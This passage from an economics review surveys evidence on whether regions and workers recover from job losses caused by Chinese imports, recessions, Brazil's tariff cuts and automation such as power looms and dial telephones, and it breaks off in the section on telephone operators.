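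By 2021 there was enough data for a better test, because the shock had stopped growing. China supplied 23.4% of America's manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) followed the zones to 2019 and found that the damage had outlasted the surge by nearly a decade. It estimates that import competition lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual fall. A lower overall employment rate accounted for 86% of that 1.54-point loss, so other work had made up for very little of it.

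Zones did worse if they had few college graduates or depended on a narrow set of industries. Income per person fell too, and government payments replaced only a small part of the loss.

This looks like hysteresis, but the cause hadn't gone away. China's share of American manufactured imports had stopped rising but hadn't fallen, so we can't tell from the 2021 study whether the old industries would have come back if the imports had disappeared.

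### More jobs, but a smaller share of people in work

Totals for a zone don't show whether the people working there in 2019 are the same people who worked there in 2000. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn, Jones, Setzler and colleagues, 2025) follows individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019, using Census Bureau records linked to data on age, birthplace and education.

The table shows the effect of one extra standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how much zones typically differ in exposure. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points. All the figures are relative to less exposed zones.

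| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Employment-to-population ratio | −1.36 | −0.98 |

Only 10.6% of working-age adults had manufacturing jobs in 2000, so a fall of 1.4 points means about one in seven of those jobs disappeared. The loss kept growing after the import surge ended. All of the recovery in total employment came after 2010, and most of it after 2014, so anyone using data only up to 2010 would have concluded that these places weren't recovering.

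The population grew faster than the number of jobs, so a zone could gain jobs even as the share of its people who worked fell.

Suppose a zone had 100,000 working-age adults in 2000 and 70,000 of them had jobs, an employment ratio of 70%. Suppose also that nothing changed in less exposed zones, so the estimated differences between zones equal the changes in this one.

1. By 2019 the zone has lost 1,380 manufacturing jobs and gained 3,490 others. It now has 72,110 jobs, which is 2,110 more than before.
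2. Its working-age population has grown by about 5%, in line with the main estimate by Autor and colleagues, and is now 105,000.
3. The ratio is 72,110 divided by 105,000, or 68.7%. It has fallen by 1.3 points.

To keep the ratio at 70%, the zone would have needed 73,500 jobs. The fall in this example is slightly larger than the 0.98 points in the table because the starting point is assumed and the population figure is rounded.

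The 2019 estimates are not very precise. The range of plausible values (the 95% confidence interval) for the change in the ratio runs from a fall of about 2.1 points to a rise of about 0.2, so a full recovery is still possible. For total jobs, the range runs from a gain of roughly 0.1 to one of 4.1, which barely excludes zero.

The population estimate also depends on the method. When Autor and colleagues adjust for each zone's age mix in 1990, or for how fast its population had been growing since 1970, the extra growth shrinks from 5% to 3%. In the example, growth of 3% would leave the ratio at almost exactly 70%, although the same adjustments might change the job figures too.

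This partly conflicts with the 2021 study, in which Autor and colleagues found modest net departures among immigrants and among American-born adults aged 25 to 39. That study adjusted for many more features of each zone, including its immigrant share, and this may explain part of the difference. The two studies' results are closer on the employment ratio than on population, so the gain in total jobs is less certain than the finding on the employment ratio.

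### Who filled the new jobs

The worker records allow an exact split of the 2.11-point gain by where each worker was in 2000. In the table, a plus sign means the group added to employment in exposed zones by 2019.

| Source of the change in employment | Points |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who had since started work | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who had since found one | +1.04 |
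| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers passing the age of 64 | +0.10 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
| More workers dropping out of employment | −0.42 |
| Total | +2.11 |

So the recovery came mainly from people who had been too young to work when the shock began. The second-largest group was adults entering the records for the first time, and all of its net contribution came from immigrants, many of whom had come to the United States after 2000.

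Autor and colleagues considered whether exposed zones already had more children in 2000, who would have grown up and found work anyway, but found no such pattern. The influx of young workers also began a decade after the shock, which suggests it was partly a response to how the local economy had changed.

Net moves from manufacturing into other local jobs came to just 0.20 points, or about 6% of the growth in those jobs. More than half of the decline in manufacturing employment came from young people not going into factory work, and most of those young people didn't have degrees.

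Women account for 1.54 of the 2.11 points, and college graduates for 1.92. These groups overlap, since many of the new workers were women with degrees. Hispanic workers and a group made up mostly of Asian Americans and Asian immigrants account for all the net growth. Employment of white and Black workers was roughly unchanged, because gains among graduates offset losses among people without degrees.

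Health care and education added the most jobs, 1.59 points in total. The growth was in doctors' offices, pharmacies, hospitals, nursing homes and schools. Grocery stores and supercentres added 0.60 points and restaurants 0.40.

Many of these jobs paid worse than the ones they replaced. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries with above-average pay premiums, compared with 39% of workers outside manufacturing. All the net job growth in exposed zones was in industries with below-average premiums. About 62% of it was in jobs whose pay would have ranked in the bottom third of American earnings in 2000.

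By 2019, employment among people without degrees had recovered, but their employment in well-paid jobs had not. Their employment in the top third of earnings was 0.79 points lower, while graduates' was 0.92 points higher. Top-third employment looks almost unchanged for workers as a whole because these two changes nearly cancel out.

#### Where the demand came from

A town that sells less to the rest of the world normally has less to spend on its own shops and clinics, so it isn't obvious why local services grew so much.

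Autor and colleagues suggest that retirement benefits helped. Factory workers in exposed zones tended to stay there as they aged. When they retired, they could claim Social Security (the federal pension) and Medicare (federal health insurance, mainly for people over 65). These benefits brought in money from outside the zone, much of it for health care. Nurses and other younger workers moved in to meet the demand, bringing families who needed schools.

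Autor and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it directly, but it fits several of their other results. The population over 65 grew by about 9% more in exposed zones, or 3% to 5% more after adjusting for earlier population trends. Health and education led the job growth, and the 2021 study had found that most of the extra government payments to these zones were Social Security and Medicare. Services also need more workers per dollar of output than factories, so employment could rise even while local income fell.

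If the explanation is right, the recovery depended partly on other people's wages, because payroll taxes fund most of Social Security. A few hundred struggling towns can rely on this support for decades, but it would be much weaker if wages were falling everywhere at once.

### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues followed people who already had manufacturing jobs in 2000. In 2010, their employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports. By 2019, most of that gap had closed.

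Out of every 1,000 such workers who were still of working age in 2019, the extra exposure had these effects:

- about 12 fewer were still in manufacturing in the same zone;
- about 16 fewer had a job in another zone;
- about 25 more had a job outside manufacturing in the same zone;
- about 3 fewer had a job at all.

The drop in moves to other zones contradicts the usual assumption that workers leave a place when its jobs disappear. Autor and colleagues list several possible reasons. Family ties or a lack of money may have kept people at home, and falling house prices made it cheaper to stay. The places they might have moved to may also have been losing factory jobs.

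Finding work again did not restore people's prospects of good pay. Among workers who started in the middle third of earnings, about 19 fewer per 1,000 were in the top third by 2019 than among similar workers elsewhere. Most of that shortfall was among people who had stayed in manufacturing in the same zone, so keeping a factory job didn't protect them. Among workers who started in the bottom third, about 16 fewer per 1,000 had reached the top third. Those who started in the top third had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere.

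Industry premiums show a similar pattern. Of the workers who began in high-premium industries, nearly as many as before had a job in 2019, but about 9 per 1,000 had moved to low-premium industries. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues conclude that incumbents mostly kept working, did not fully recover their lost earnings, and grew older in places that were changing around them.

#### Were the job losses permanent?

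For incumbents as a whole, Autor and colleagues' estimates don't support the "permanent falls in employment" they refer to at the end of their account of these workers. The 2019 shortfall is 0.33 points with a standard error of 0.28, too small to distinguish from zero, and a few pages earlier they describe employment as having mostly converged again. The claim holds up better for people who started on low or middling pay, whose employment was still lower by 0.88 and 0.57 points respectively. Even for them, 19 years of data can't establish that the loss is permanent, only that it is long-lasting.

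However, the 2019 figures leave out many of the workers most likely to have suffered a lifelong loss. Autor and colleagues stop counting people once they turn 65, so that ordinary retirement doesn't look like joblessness. The 2019 count therefore excludes everyone who was older than 45 in 2000, so some of the apparent recovery could come from the worst-hit workers reaching retirement age.

The averages also cover every manufacturing worker in a zone, including those whose plants never closed. Suppose one worker in 50 lost her job because of the shock and earned 20% less from then on. Average pay would fall by only 0.4%. So small average effects are consistent with the heavy losses that studies of mass layoffs find among people who lost their jobs.

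### Did the country as a whole lose?

These estimates compare places with each other, so they miss any effect the places share and don't measure what trade with China did to the country as a whole. If exposed zones ended up with 2% fewer jobs than other zones, they might have lost 3% while the others lost 1%, or lost 1% while the others gained 1% from cheaper parts and new export orders. For the same reason, the extra 2.11 points of employment in exposed zones by 2019 doesn't show that Chinese imports created jobs nationally.

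AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that people have widely misread the China-shock studies on this point, partly because the studies themselves make questionable claims. The 2013 paper does include a national estimate, a loss of 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, or about a fifth of the total decline. Autor and colleagues multiplied the local effect by the national growth in imports, counting only the roughly 48% of that growth that they attribute to changes in China. They present the result as a benchmark that depends on assuming that a zone with no exposure neither gained nor lost jobs because of China. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor gives a broader figure of 2.4 million jobs lost by 2011, including 1 million in manufacturing.

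In a comment on the 2021 study, Bertrand (2021) also asked how much of the national decline in manufacturing the shock can explain. She added that this question doesn't affect the finding that some communities suffered lasting damage. That seems right, since comparing places gives good evidence about which ones fell behind.

#### Jobs that moved within firms

Some of the apparent job loss may have been companies changing what they do. Autor and colleagues report that, according to Bloom and colleagues (2024), about 40% of the shift from manufacturing to service jobs that trade caused between 1997 and 2007 happened within firms. A company might close a factory in one zone and expand its offices in another, so much of the loss disappears when its jobs are counted nationwide.

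Autor and colleagues reply that most workers didn't follow the jobs that moved. Manufacturing workers in exposed zones rarely switched to other sectors and became less likely to take work elsewhere, so the firms must have filled their new positions largely with other people. Both findings can be true, and together they show the same pattern inside companies as in the exposed zones.

#### Cheaper goods and exports

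Economists who model the whole economy generally find that the United States gained a little from trade with China. Consumers gained from lower prices, and some firms from cheaper inputs. A prominent model by Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) relies on workers gradually moving to places with better opportunities.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson accept that the total gain was probably positive. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that nothing in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP. They dispute how the gain was distributed. They measured income differences between regions about four times as large as standard models generate. Even with generous estimates of how much cheaper goods became, they calculate that a substantial number of zones ended up with lower real incomes. The 2025 results also conflict with models like Caliendo's, which predict that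 more workers will move out of exposed zones, because fewer did.

The effect of exports is harder to determine. Autor and colleagues cite Feenstra and colleagues (2019), who found that trade overall increased American manufacturing employment in the 2000s, but respond that this is hard to reconcile with how far manufacturing employment fell in those years. Exports to China, at least, offered little relief. Between 2000 and 2012, American manufactured imports from China grew about four times as much as manufactured exports to China.

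### Why Germany and Japan fared better

German regions that competed with Chinese goods lost jobs too, but Chinese buyers wanted German cars and machine tools. Autor and colleagues report that job growth in the exporting regions counteracted the losses elsewhere. Switzerland's losses were also limited, but the United Kingdom, where imports surged without comparable growth in exports, did about as badly as the United States.

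In Japan, areas specialising in industries with fast-growing Chinese imports gained jobs, according to studies that Autor and colleagues review. Many of those imports were parts and materials for Japanese factories, so cheaper supplies helped local firms expand. Exports were also growing. A study of French firms also found that the type of import mattered. Employment fell at firms whose products faced Chinese competition, but not at firms that could buy cheaper inputs from China.

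German workers in import-competing industries still had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries, even though the country's exporters were hiring.

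## Do regions recover from other kinds of job loss?

Most regions that lose a lot of jobs start growing again within a few years, but they usually stay behind places that lost fewer. Some of what looks like recovery comes from people moving away or not moving in. Chinese imports kept rising for more than a decade, which makes it hard to tell slow recovery from continuing job losses. Recessions and one-off tariff cuts have clearer beginnings and ends, so they show more clearly what happens after a shock stops.

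### Recovery by moving away

For many years economists were optimistic about how American states adjust to job loss. *Regional Evolutions* (Blanchard and Katz, 1992) studied four decades of state data and found that when a state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal, relative to the rest of the country, within five to seven years, and its wages recovered in about ten years. Most of the jobs never came back, and unemployment fell because workers left.

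A simple identity shows how a state can lose jobs for good and still return to normal unemployment:

E = (1 − u) × p × N

Here E is the number of residents with a job, u is the unemployment rate, p is the share of residents who are working or looking for work, and N is the population. If E falls, at least one of the other three has to change.

Suppose a place has 1,000 residents. Of these, 600 are in the labour force and 570 have jobs, so unemployment is 5%. It then loses 57 jobs, leaving 513. If everyone stays and keeps looking for work, unemployment rises to 14.5%. If a tenth of the residents leave, 900 remain, with 540 in the labour force, and unemployment is back at 5%, although employment is still 513.

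Blanchard and Katz estimated what typically follows when a state's employment falls by 1% relative to the country's.

1. In the first year, unemployment rises by about 0.3 percentage points and the participation rate falls by about 0.2.
2. Wages fall too, by up to 0.4% in manufacturing after six years. Cheaper labour attracts some employers, but too few to replace the lost jobs.
3. House prices also drop, so pay buys nearly as much as before. People therefore leave mainly because they can't find work.
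4. The job loss deepens to about 2% after four years and settles at about 1.3%. People keep leaving until unemployment is back to normal.

Blanchard and Katz calculated that for every 100 jobs a state lost, about 65 people moved away within the first year. They inferred these moves by taking the number of jobs lost and subtracting the people who became unemployed or left the labour force. When they used a household survey to count jobs, the figure dropped to 40.

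Their account is also consistent with lasting harm to individuals. Some older workers retired early after a shock and never worked again. The participation rate still recovered within seven years because by then those workers would have retired anyway.

Blanchard had helped popularise the idea of hysteresis with his work on European unemployment. He and Katz found it implausible for American states, because those with slow job growth didn't have clearly higher unemployment.

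### Do people still move?

*Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States* (Dao, Furceri and Loungani, 2017) compared Blanchard and Katz's migration figures with direct records of moves between states, which begin in the early 1990s, and found that they didn't match. Blanchard and Katz had assumed that any unexpected change in a state's employment came from a change in employers' demand for workers. But if families leave Ohio for Florida for the weather, employment in Ohio also falls, and the method treats their move as a response to lost jobs.

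Dao and colleagues instead predicted each state's job losses from its mix of industries, much as the China-shock studies measure exposure. They found no statistically significant net departures in the first year, and almost all of the shock showed up as unemployment. Migration still mattered in the long run, but the population response to bad shocks was less than a third as large when estimated on data up to 2013 as when estimated on data up to 1990.

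In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2025), Foschi, House and colleagues disagree that migration has become less responsive. They applied four measures of local demand to states, commuting zones and counties. In the year of a shock, changes in unemployment accounted for about 80% of the change in employment, but after five years changes in population accounted for roughly 60%. Using state data back to the 1950s, they found no decline in how much population changes for a given change in employment, even though Americans now move between states less often overall.

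Part of this disagreement arises because Dao and colleagues measure the change in population relative to the size of the shock, while Foschi and colleagues measure it relative to the change in employment. Suppose a shock of a certain size once cut a state's employment by 10,000 and its population by 6,000, and a shock of the same size today cuts them by 5,000 and 3,000. The population response has halved by the first measure but is still 60% by the second. Dao and colleagues did find that employment had also become less sensitive to shocks, so both results could be right. The two papers still conflict over whether people respond more to positive shocks than to negative ones. Dao and colleagues found that they respond much more, while Foschi and colleagues found no significant difference.

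Even on the more favourable estimate, about 40% of the jobs a region loses are still matched five years later by people who are unemployed or have left the labour force. The people who move away are disproportionately aged 20 to 35.

### Gaps that last for decades

The same places have low employment decade after decade, which is odd if people move towards jobs. Amior and Manning (2017) tried to explain this in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, using census data on 722 American commuting zones going back to 1950. Differences in climate, age and education didn't account for it.

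They estimate that population change alone would close about 40% of a gap in the employment rate over ten years. But employment also falls as residents leave, so 68% of the gap remains after a decade. At that rate, a gap of 10% would shrink to 6.8% after ten years, 4.6% after twenty and 3.1% after thirty.

That is slow, but still too fast to explain the observed gaps. Amior and Manning conclude that areas specialising in a declining industry lose jobs in one decade and again in the next, so their populations never catch up.

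Hershbein and Stuart (2023), in *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, found that single recessions did lasting damage to local employment. They studied the five American recessions between 1973 and 2009, counting the two in the early 1980s as one, and compared metropolitan areas that lost many jobs with areas that lost few. Relative to the others, an area that lost an extra 10% of its jobs in a recession still had 11% fewer jobs seven to nine years after the recession ended, but its working-age population was only 5.8% smaller.

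An area with a million working-age residents and 600,000 jobs has a jobs-to-residents ratio of 60%. After such a recession, it would have about 534,000 jobs and 942,000 working-age residents, a ratio of a little under 57%. Earnings per person also stayed lower, and falling local prices offset only 20% to 30% of that loss.

Here lower population accounts for about half of the lost employment, fairly close to the 60% that Foschi and colleagues estimate, though one team calls migration an important adjustment and the other calls it limited. Both found that changes in arrivals matter more than changes in departures. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, hard-hit areas lost population because fewer people moved in, even though fewer also moved out. Someone who might have taken a job in Detroit could go instead to Williston, North Dakota, where an oil boom roughly doubled the population between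 2010 and 2020. That does little for a person in Detroit who has already lost a job.

The full recovery that Blanchard and Katz found can be explained by their method. It estimates from year-to-year changes how quickly a state returns to normal, then projects that forward, much like the carry-over equation for European unemployment. With few years of data, such estimates tend to overstate recovery. Hershbein and Stuart created artificial data in which a job loss permanently lowered the employment ratio, and the older method still showed the ratio recovering. Blanchard and Katz's main estimates used thirteen years of data, and even a hundred would not have fixed this problem.

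Hershbein and Stuart also looked for the repeated shocks that Amior and Manning describe and didn't find them. Employment dropped during the recession and then stayed on a lower path, without further sudden falls, and controlling for each area's industries changed little. Both studies could be right, since Amior and Manning look at decade-long industrial change and Hershbein and Stuart look at short recessions. Some places are probably hit repeatedly, while others are hit once and don't catch up.

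These are relative losses, as in the China-shock research. Employment in the hard-hit areas grew again after recessions, but it never returned to its earlier level relative to other areas.

#### The same people after the Great Recession

In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2019) used administrative records to follow individuals after the recession of 2007–2009, because low employment in a region could simply mean that its most employable residents had left. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in an area, people from that area were over 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015.

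By then, the labour market appeared to have recovered, judging by unemployment rates. But these rates leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so they can return to normal while many of those people remain jobless. People replaced little of their lost income by moving away or claiming disability insurance. Older people and low earners did worst.

Yagan also found the effect among workers who had all gone through mass layoffs, so the local economy mattered even among people who had lost jobs in the same way. Scaled up to the whole country, his estimate would account for over half of the fall in age-adjusted employment between 2007 and 2015, but this national figure is less certain than the local estimate, as with the China shock.

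Young people again did better. Hershbein and Stuart cite Rinz's finding that employment recovered faster among Americans born between 1981 and 1996, and that the average effect is smaller when the sample includes a wider range of ages.

### Brazil, where the losses grew

*Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021), a study of South Africa, recounts that until the 2010s economists generally expected regional losses from trade to fade as workers changed industry, retired or died. Evidence from Brazil later changed this view.

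Between 1990 and 1995, the Brazilian government cut its average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8%. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming and mining lost little. After 1995, tariffs stayed roughly the same. Brazil is a cleaner test than the China shock because the policy change was over within five years.

*Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) compared regions whose industries lost a lot of trade protection with regions whose industries lost little. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. If people had been moving away from low wages, as the standard theory assumes, the gap should have narrowed.

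An earlier draft, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (2014), reports that losses in formal employment, meaning registered jobs with legal protections, grew for more than a decade and began to level off only in the late 2000s. Many people in the worst-hit regions were out of work in the medium run and later found informal jobs, which tend to pay less and offer fewer protections. Counting informal jobs would therefore show more recovery than counting formal jobs alone. The size of the regions' working-age populations didn't change in response to the reform.

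Dix-Carneiro and Kovak argue that this happens because capital and firms leave slowly. Suppose a clothing factory has 100 sewing machines when the tariff falls. The machines are paid for and have little resale value, so the owner keeps them running as long as sales cover wages and cloth. But at the new, lower price of clothes, it isn't worth buying replacements. If ten machines wear out each year, the factory sheds workers every year for a decade, long after the tariff has stopped changing. Meanwhile, new investors build elsewhere.

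Local productivity can fall as well. Firms often do better near other firms because they can share suppliers and find experienced staff, benefits that economists call agglomeration economies. As factories close, the remaining ones lose some of these benefits, and a few that could have survived the tariff cut shut down too.

The number of firms in the affected regions shrank gradually, and Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that later shocks didn't explain the pattern. It is harder to say how much of the loss came from slow-moving capital and how much from falling productivity, because both would make losses build up over time.

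### Coal country, Pittsburgh, Boston and Detroit

Coal regions have particular difficulty recovering because mine shafts and the railways that serve them have few other uses. Blanchard and Katz list West Virginia, in the Appalachian coalfields, among the states where jobs grew much more slowly than in the country as a whole both from 1950 to 1970 and from 1970 to 1990. Its unemployment rate averaged more than 9% between 1970 and 1990, although departures should have brought it back to the national level. In 1985 it was above 12%, the highest of any state in their data. After forty years of slow job growth, West Virginia still did not have a normal labour market, though these statewide figures can't isolate the effect of mine closures.

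Pittsburgh and Boston are the usual examples of recovery. Pittsburgh lost most of its steel industry, and its largest employers now include hospitals and universities. But Amior and Manning note that, of the 50 largest American commuting zones in 1950, only Pittsburgh's lost population over the next six decades. It recovered largely in the way Blanchard and Katz describe, as a smaller place. The recovery also came late for many who had lost their jobs. In the Pennsylvania layoff study, workers displaced around Pittsburgh had larger long-term losses than those displaced around Philadelphia.

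Boston recovered less smoothly than its reputation suggests. Massachusetts boomed in the early 1980s on minicomputers and finance, but its unemployment rate rose from 3.2% in 1987 to 9% in 1991. Boston house prices had gone from 17% above the national average in 1979 to 72% above it in 1987, and wages had risen faster than expected from the usual pattern, so Blanchard and Katz suspected that the boom had helped cause the bust. By the end of the 1990s, the state's unemployment rate was again below the national rate.

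Detroit is the standard example of a failure to recover. The city had more than 1.8 million residents in 1950 and about 640,000 in 2020. Some of those who left only moved to the suburbs, and the population of the wider commuting zone did not shrink between 1950 and 2010. Still, the Detroit area did worse than the typical metropolitan area in all five recessions that Hershbein and Stuart studied.

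Boston and Pittsburgh had universities, hospitals and other employers that didn't depend on one product, while Detroit relied on cars and West Virginia on coal. That fits the finding that zones with few graduates and a narrow set of industries did worse after the China shock. But four cases are too few to establish the pattern, especially when people choose them knowing how each one turned out. Chicago also did worse than the typical area in all five recessions, yet few people would class it with Detroit. Turnarounds are rare. Blanchard and Katz found a statistically significant change in average job growth between 1950–70 and 1970–90 in only two states, Maine and Washington.

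### Why a region stays behind

Regional hysteresis has several possible causes, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

**Housing costs.** Houses last for decades, so when a region loses jobs, the houses remain and their prices fall. This fall in prices is well documented. Cheap housing gives people a reason to stay even if work is scarce. Falling prices can also make it harder for homeowners to leave. Someone who owes $100,000 on a house now worth $90,000 has to find $10,000 before she can sell it, and then faces higher prices where jobs are plentiful. However, Amior and Manning considered whether home equity has its own effect on migration and concluded that it seems unimportant in practice.

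**Family ties.** A worker who moves may lose free childcare or be unable to look after an ageing parent. Such ties would help explain why older workers move less than people in their twenties and early thirties, but older workers also have fewer years left in which to earn back the cost of moving. Migration figures alone can't separate these two explanations.

**Shrinking tax revenue.** Suppose 10,000 households each pay $2,000 a year towards a town's schools, roads and pensions. If 2,000 households leave and costs stay the same, the rest must pay $2,500 each or accept worse services. Higher taxes or worse services give people and firms another reason to leave. Blanchard and Katz suggested that fiscal crises might deter employers despite lower wages, but they didn't test this. Federal taxes and benefits soften the effect in the United States, and aid to struggling places could offset more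 of it.

**Loss of supplier networks.** A machine shop that repairs equipment for three factories may close when two of them do, and the third then has to send its repairs out of town. Brazil provides the best evidence that such losses can build up over time. In the United States, Hershbein and Stuart found that the number of business premises stayed lower after severe recessions and employment fell in every major sector.

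When a region loses jobs, graduates move away faster than other workers, as Amior and Manning found. The region then loses people who might have started firms or attracted employers, along with their above-average spending and taxes. But Hershbein and Stuart estimate that this change in who lives there explains only some of the fall in employment and earnings. Most of the fall seems to come from lasting harm to individuals, as in the mass-layoff studies.

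These causes can reinforce each other. When an employer leaves, tax revenue falls and suppliers lose business, and both make it harder to attract a replacement.

### When losses fade and when they grow

Unemployment caused by a regional shock usually fades within a decade, more reliably than the shock's other effects. The employment ratio recovers much more slowly, if at all. After American recessions, the gap in jobs between harder-hit and other regions stayed roughly constant for years. In Brazil, the gap in formal jobs and earnings widened. Manufacturing losses also kept growing in the zones exposed to Chinese imports.

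Part of the difference is whether the cause of the job loss goes away. Recessions end, and a car plant that has laid off a shift may rehire some of the workers. Brazil's tariffs stayed low, so firms never had a reason to replace their worn-out machines. But the end of a shock doesn't guarantee recovery, since areas that had severe recessions were still behind a decade later.

Losses are also smaller where new employers arrive before the old ones are gone. Boston could draw on several industries, but Brazil's clothing regions apparently could not attract enough investment to replace capital as it wore out.

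Recovery through migration also depends on other places having more jobs. In every study of this kind of recovery, workers left for such places or newcomers chose them over the affected region. A shock that reduced the demand for workers everywhere would prevent this kind of recovery, however willing people were to move.

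## Did workers recover when machines took over their work?

Workers as a whole have recovered from past waves of automation, although in Britain that may have taken half a century. Many of the people machines replaced did not recover, and much of the later job growth went to people who had never done the old work. Automation is closer to what the disempowerment argument describes than layoffs or imports are, because recessions end and imports move work to people in another country, while a machine that does a task better and more cheaply ends the need for people to do it anywhere.

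### Handloom weavers

Spinning was the first part of the British cotton industry that machines transformed. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 18th century and 300 hours by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Hand spinners lost their work, but turning all the cheap thread into cloth still required hand weavers. Many spinners took up weaving because it was easy to learn and needed little equipment. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

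Then factories began to mechanise weaving too. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Consumer prices rose by about 10% between the early 1800s and the mid-1820s, so what weavers could buy fell even further. Witnesses told Parliament that a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s. These figures are rough, because weavers were paid by the piece and those who petitioned Parliament had reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

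People kept weaving by hand anyway. There were 184,000 handloom weavers in 1806, 240,000 in 1820 and at least 200,000 in the early 1830s. The historian David Landes thought they stayed because they valued their independence more than a factory wage. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and they preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Weavers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote.

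Power looms probably caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Most of the fall came before 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Tens of thousands of newcomers had also been crowding into the trade. But the machines ended any chance that pay would recover. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a handloom weaver.

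### How long did British wages lag behind output?

In *Engels' pause* (2009), Robert Allen argues that British workers in general, not just weavers, gained little for decades. He names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. The table shows Allen's estimates of average annual growth.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
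| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The labour share fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half in the mid-19th, then returned to 60% by about 1900.

Allen explains both the pause and its end with a model in which the capital stock changes each year as follows:

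K(t) = K(t−1) + I(t) − d × K(t−1)

In the model, the stock of machines, buildings and other capital grows when new investment exceeds what wears out each year. Investment comes from property owners' savings. New technology made capital more valuable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. The model relies on the new capital needing people to work with it, a need that AI is expected to remove in the gradual disempowerment argument.

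Other historians doubt that workers lost much of their share. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts finds that the labour share changed little. The disagreement is partly about prices. Suppose output per worker and money wages both rise by 20%, and the prices of what workers make stay the same. Employers still pay out the same share of their revenue in wages. But if food and rent become 15% more expensive, workers can buy only about 4% more of them. Their living standards lag behind output even though their share of revenue hasn't fallen.

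Crafts also thinks there was less growth to distribute than people assume. According to figures that the think tank ITIF (2020) takes from his research, output per worker rose by only 16% between 1770 and 1820, and wages rose by 12%. Gregory Clark goes further and argues that manual workers' incomes grew faster than output per person, but Allen rejects Clark's figures for both wages and output.

Acemoglu and Johnson show that estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833 run from 8% to 40%, depending on the data used. Even 40% is only about half a percent a year. Most historians agree that wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, so the dispute is mainly about how bad the preceding decades were.

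The outcome for the weavers is the same under all of these estimates. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was nearly 60 by 1840. Britain had no mass unemployment in these years, and many industries were hiring, but mostly at low pay. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new, better-paid tasks became widespread after about 1850, when railways, heavy industry and modern factories needed people for repair, design and office work. Unions and voting rights were also expanding by then, so technology may not be the only reason wages rose.

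### Telephone operators

In the telephone's first decades, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of its network with machines that let callers dial for themselves.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators. They used census records for 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 introduced dialling by 1940. These smaller cities usually switched all at once, and similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately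 fell by 50% to 80%.

#### The women who lost their jobs

Women are hard to follow through old censuses because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace telephone operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not introduced dialling.

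Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Among operators who still had jobs, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These pay figures use each occupation's typical earnings in 1940, so they miss any loss of pay within an occupation.

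Most young women in this period left paid work within ten years anyway, so many operators would not have kept the job for long. This may be why the averages look mild for the near-disappearance of a job. Women who had meant to make a career of it lost more. In a 1933 government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had found work a year later, many of them at lower pay and after a spell of unemployment.

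#### The women who came after them

Dialling removed jobs that had employed about 0.7% of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired. Yet the group's employment rate didn't measurably change. The estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.9. That range includes a fall as large as the original loss of jobs, so the employment rate alone is weak evidence of a full recovery.

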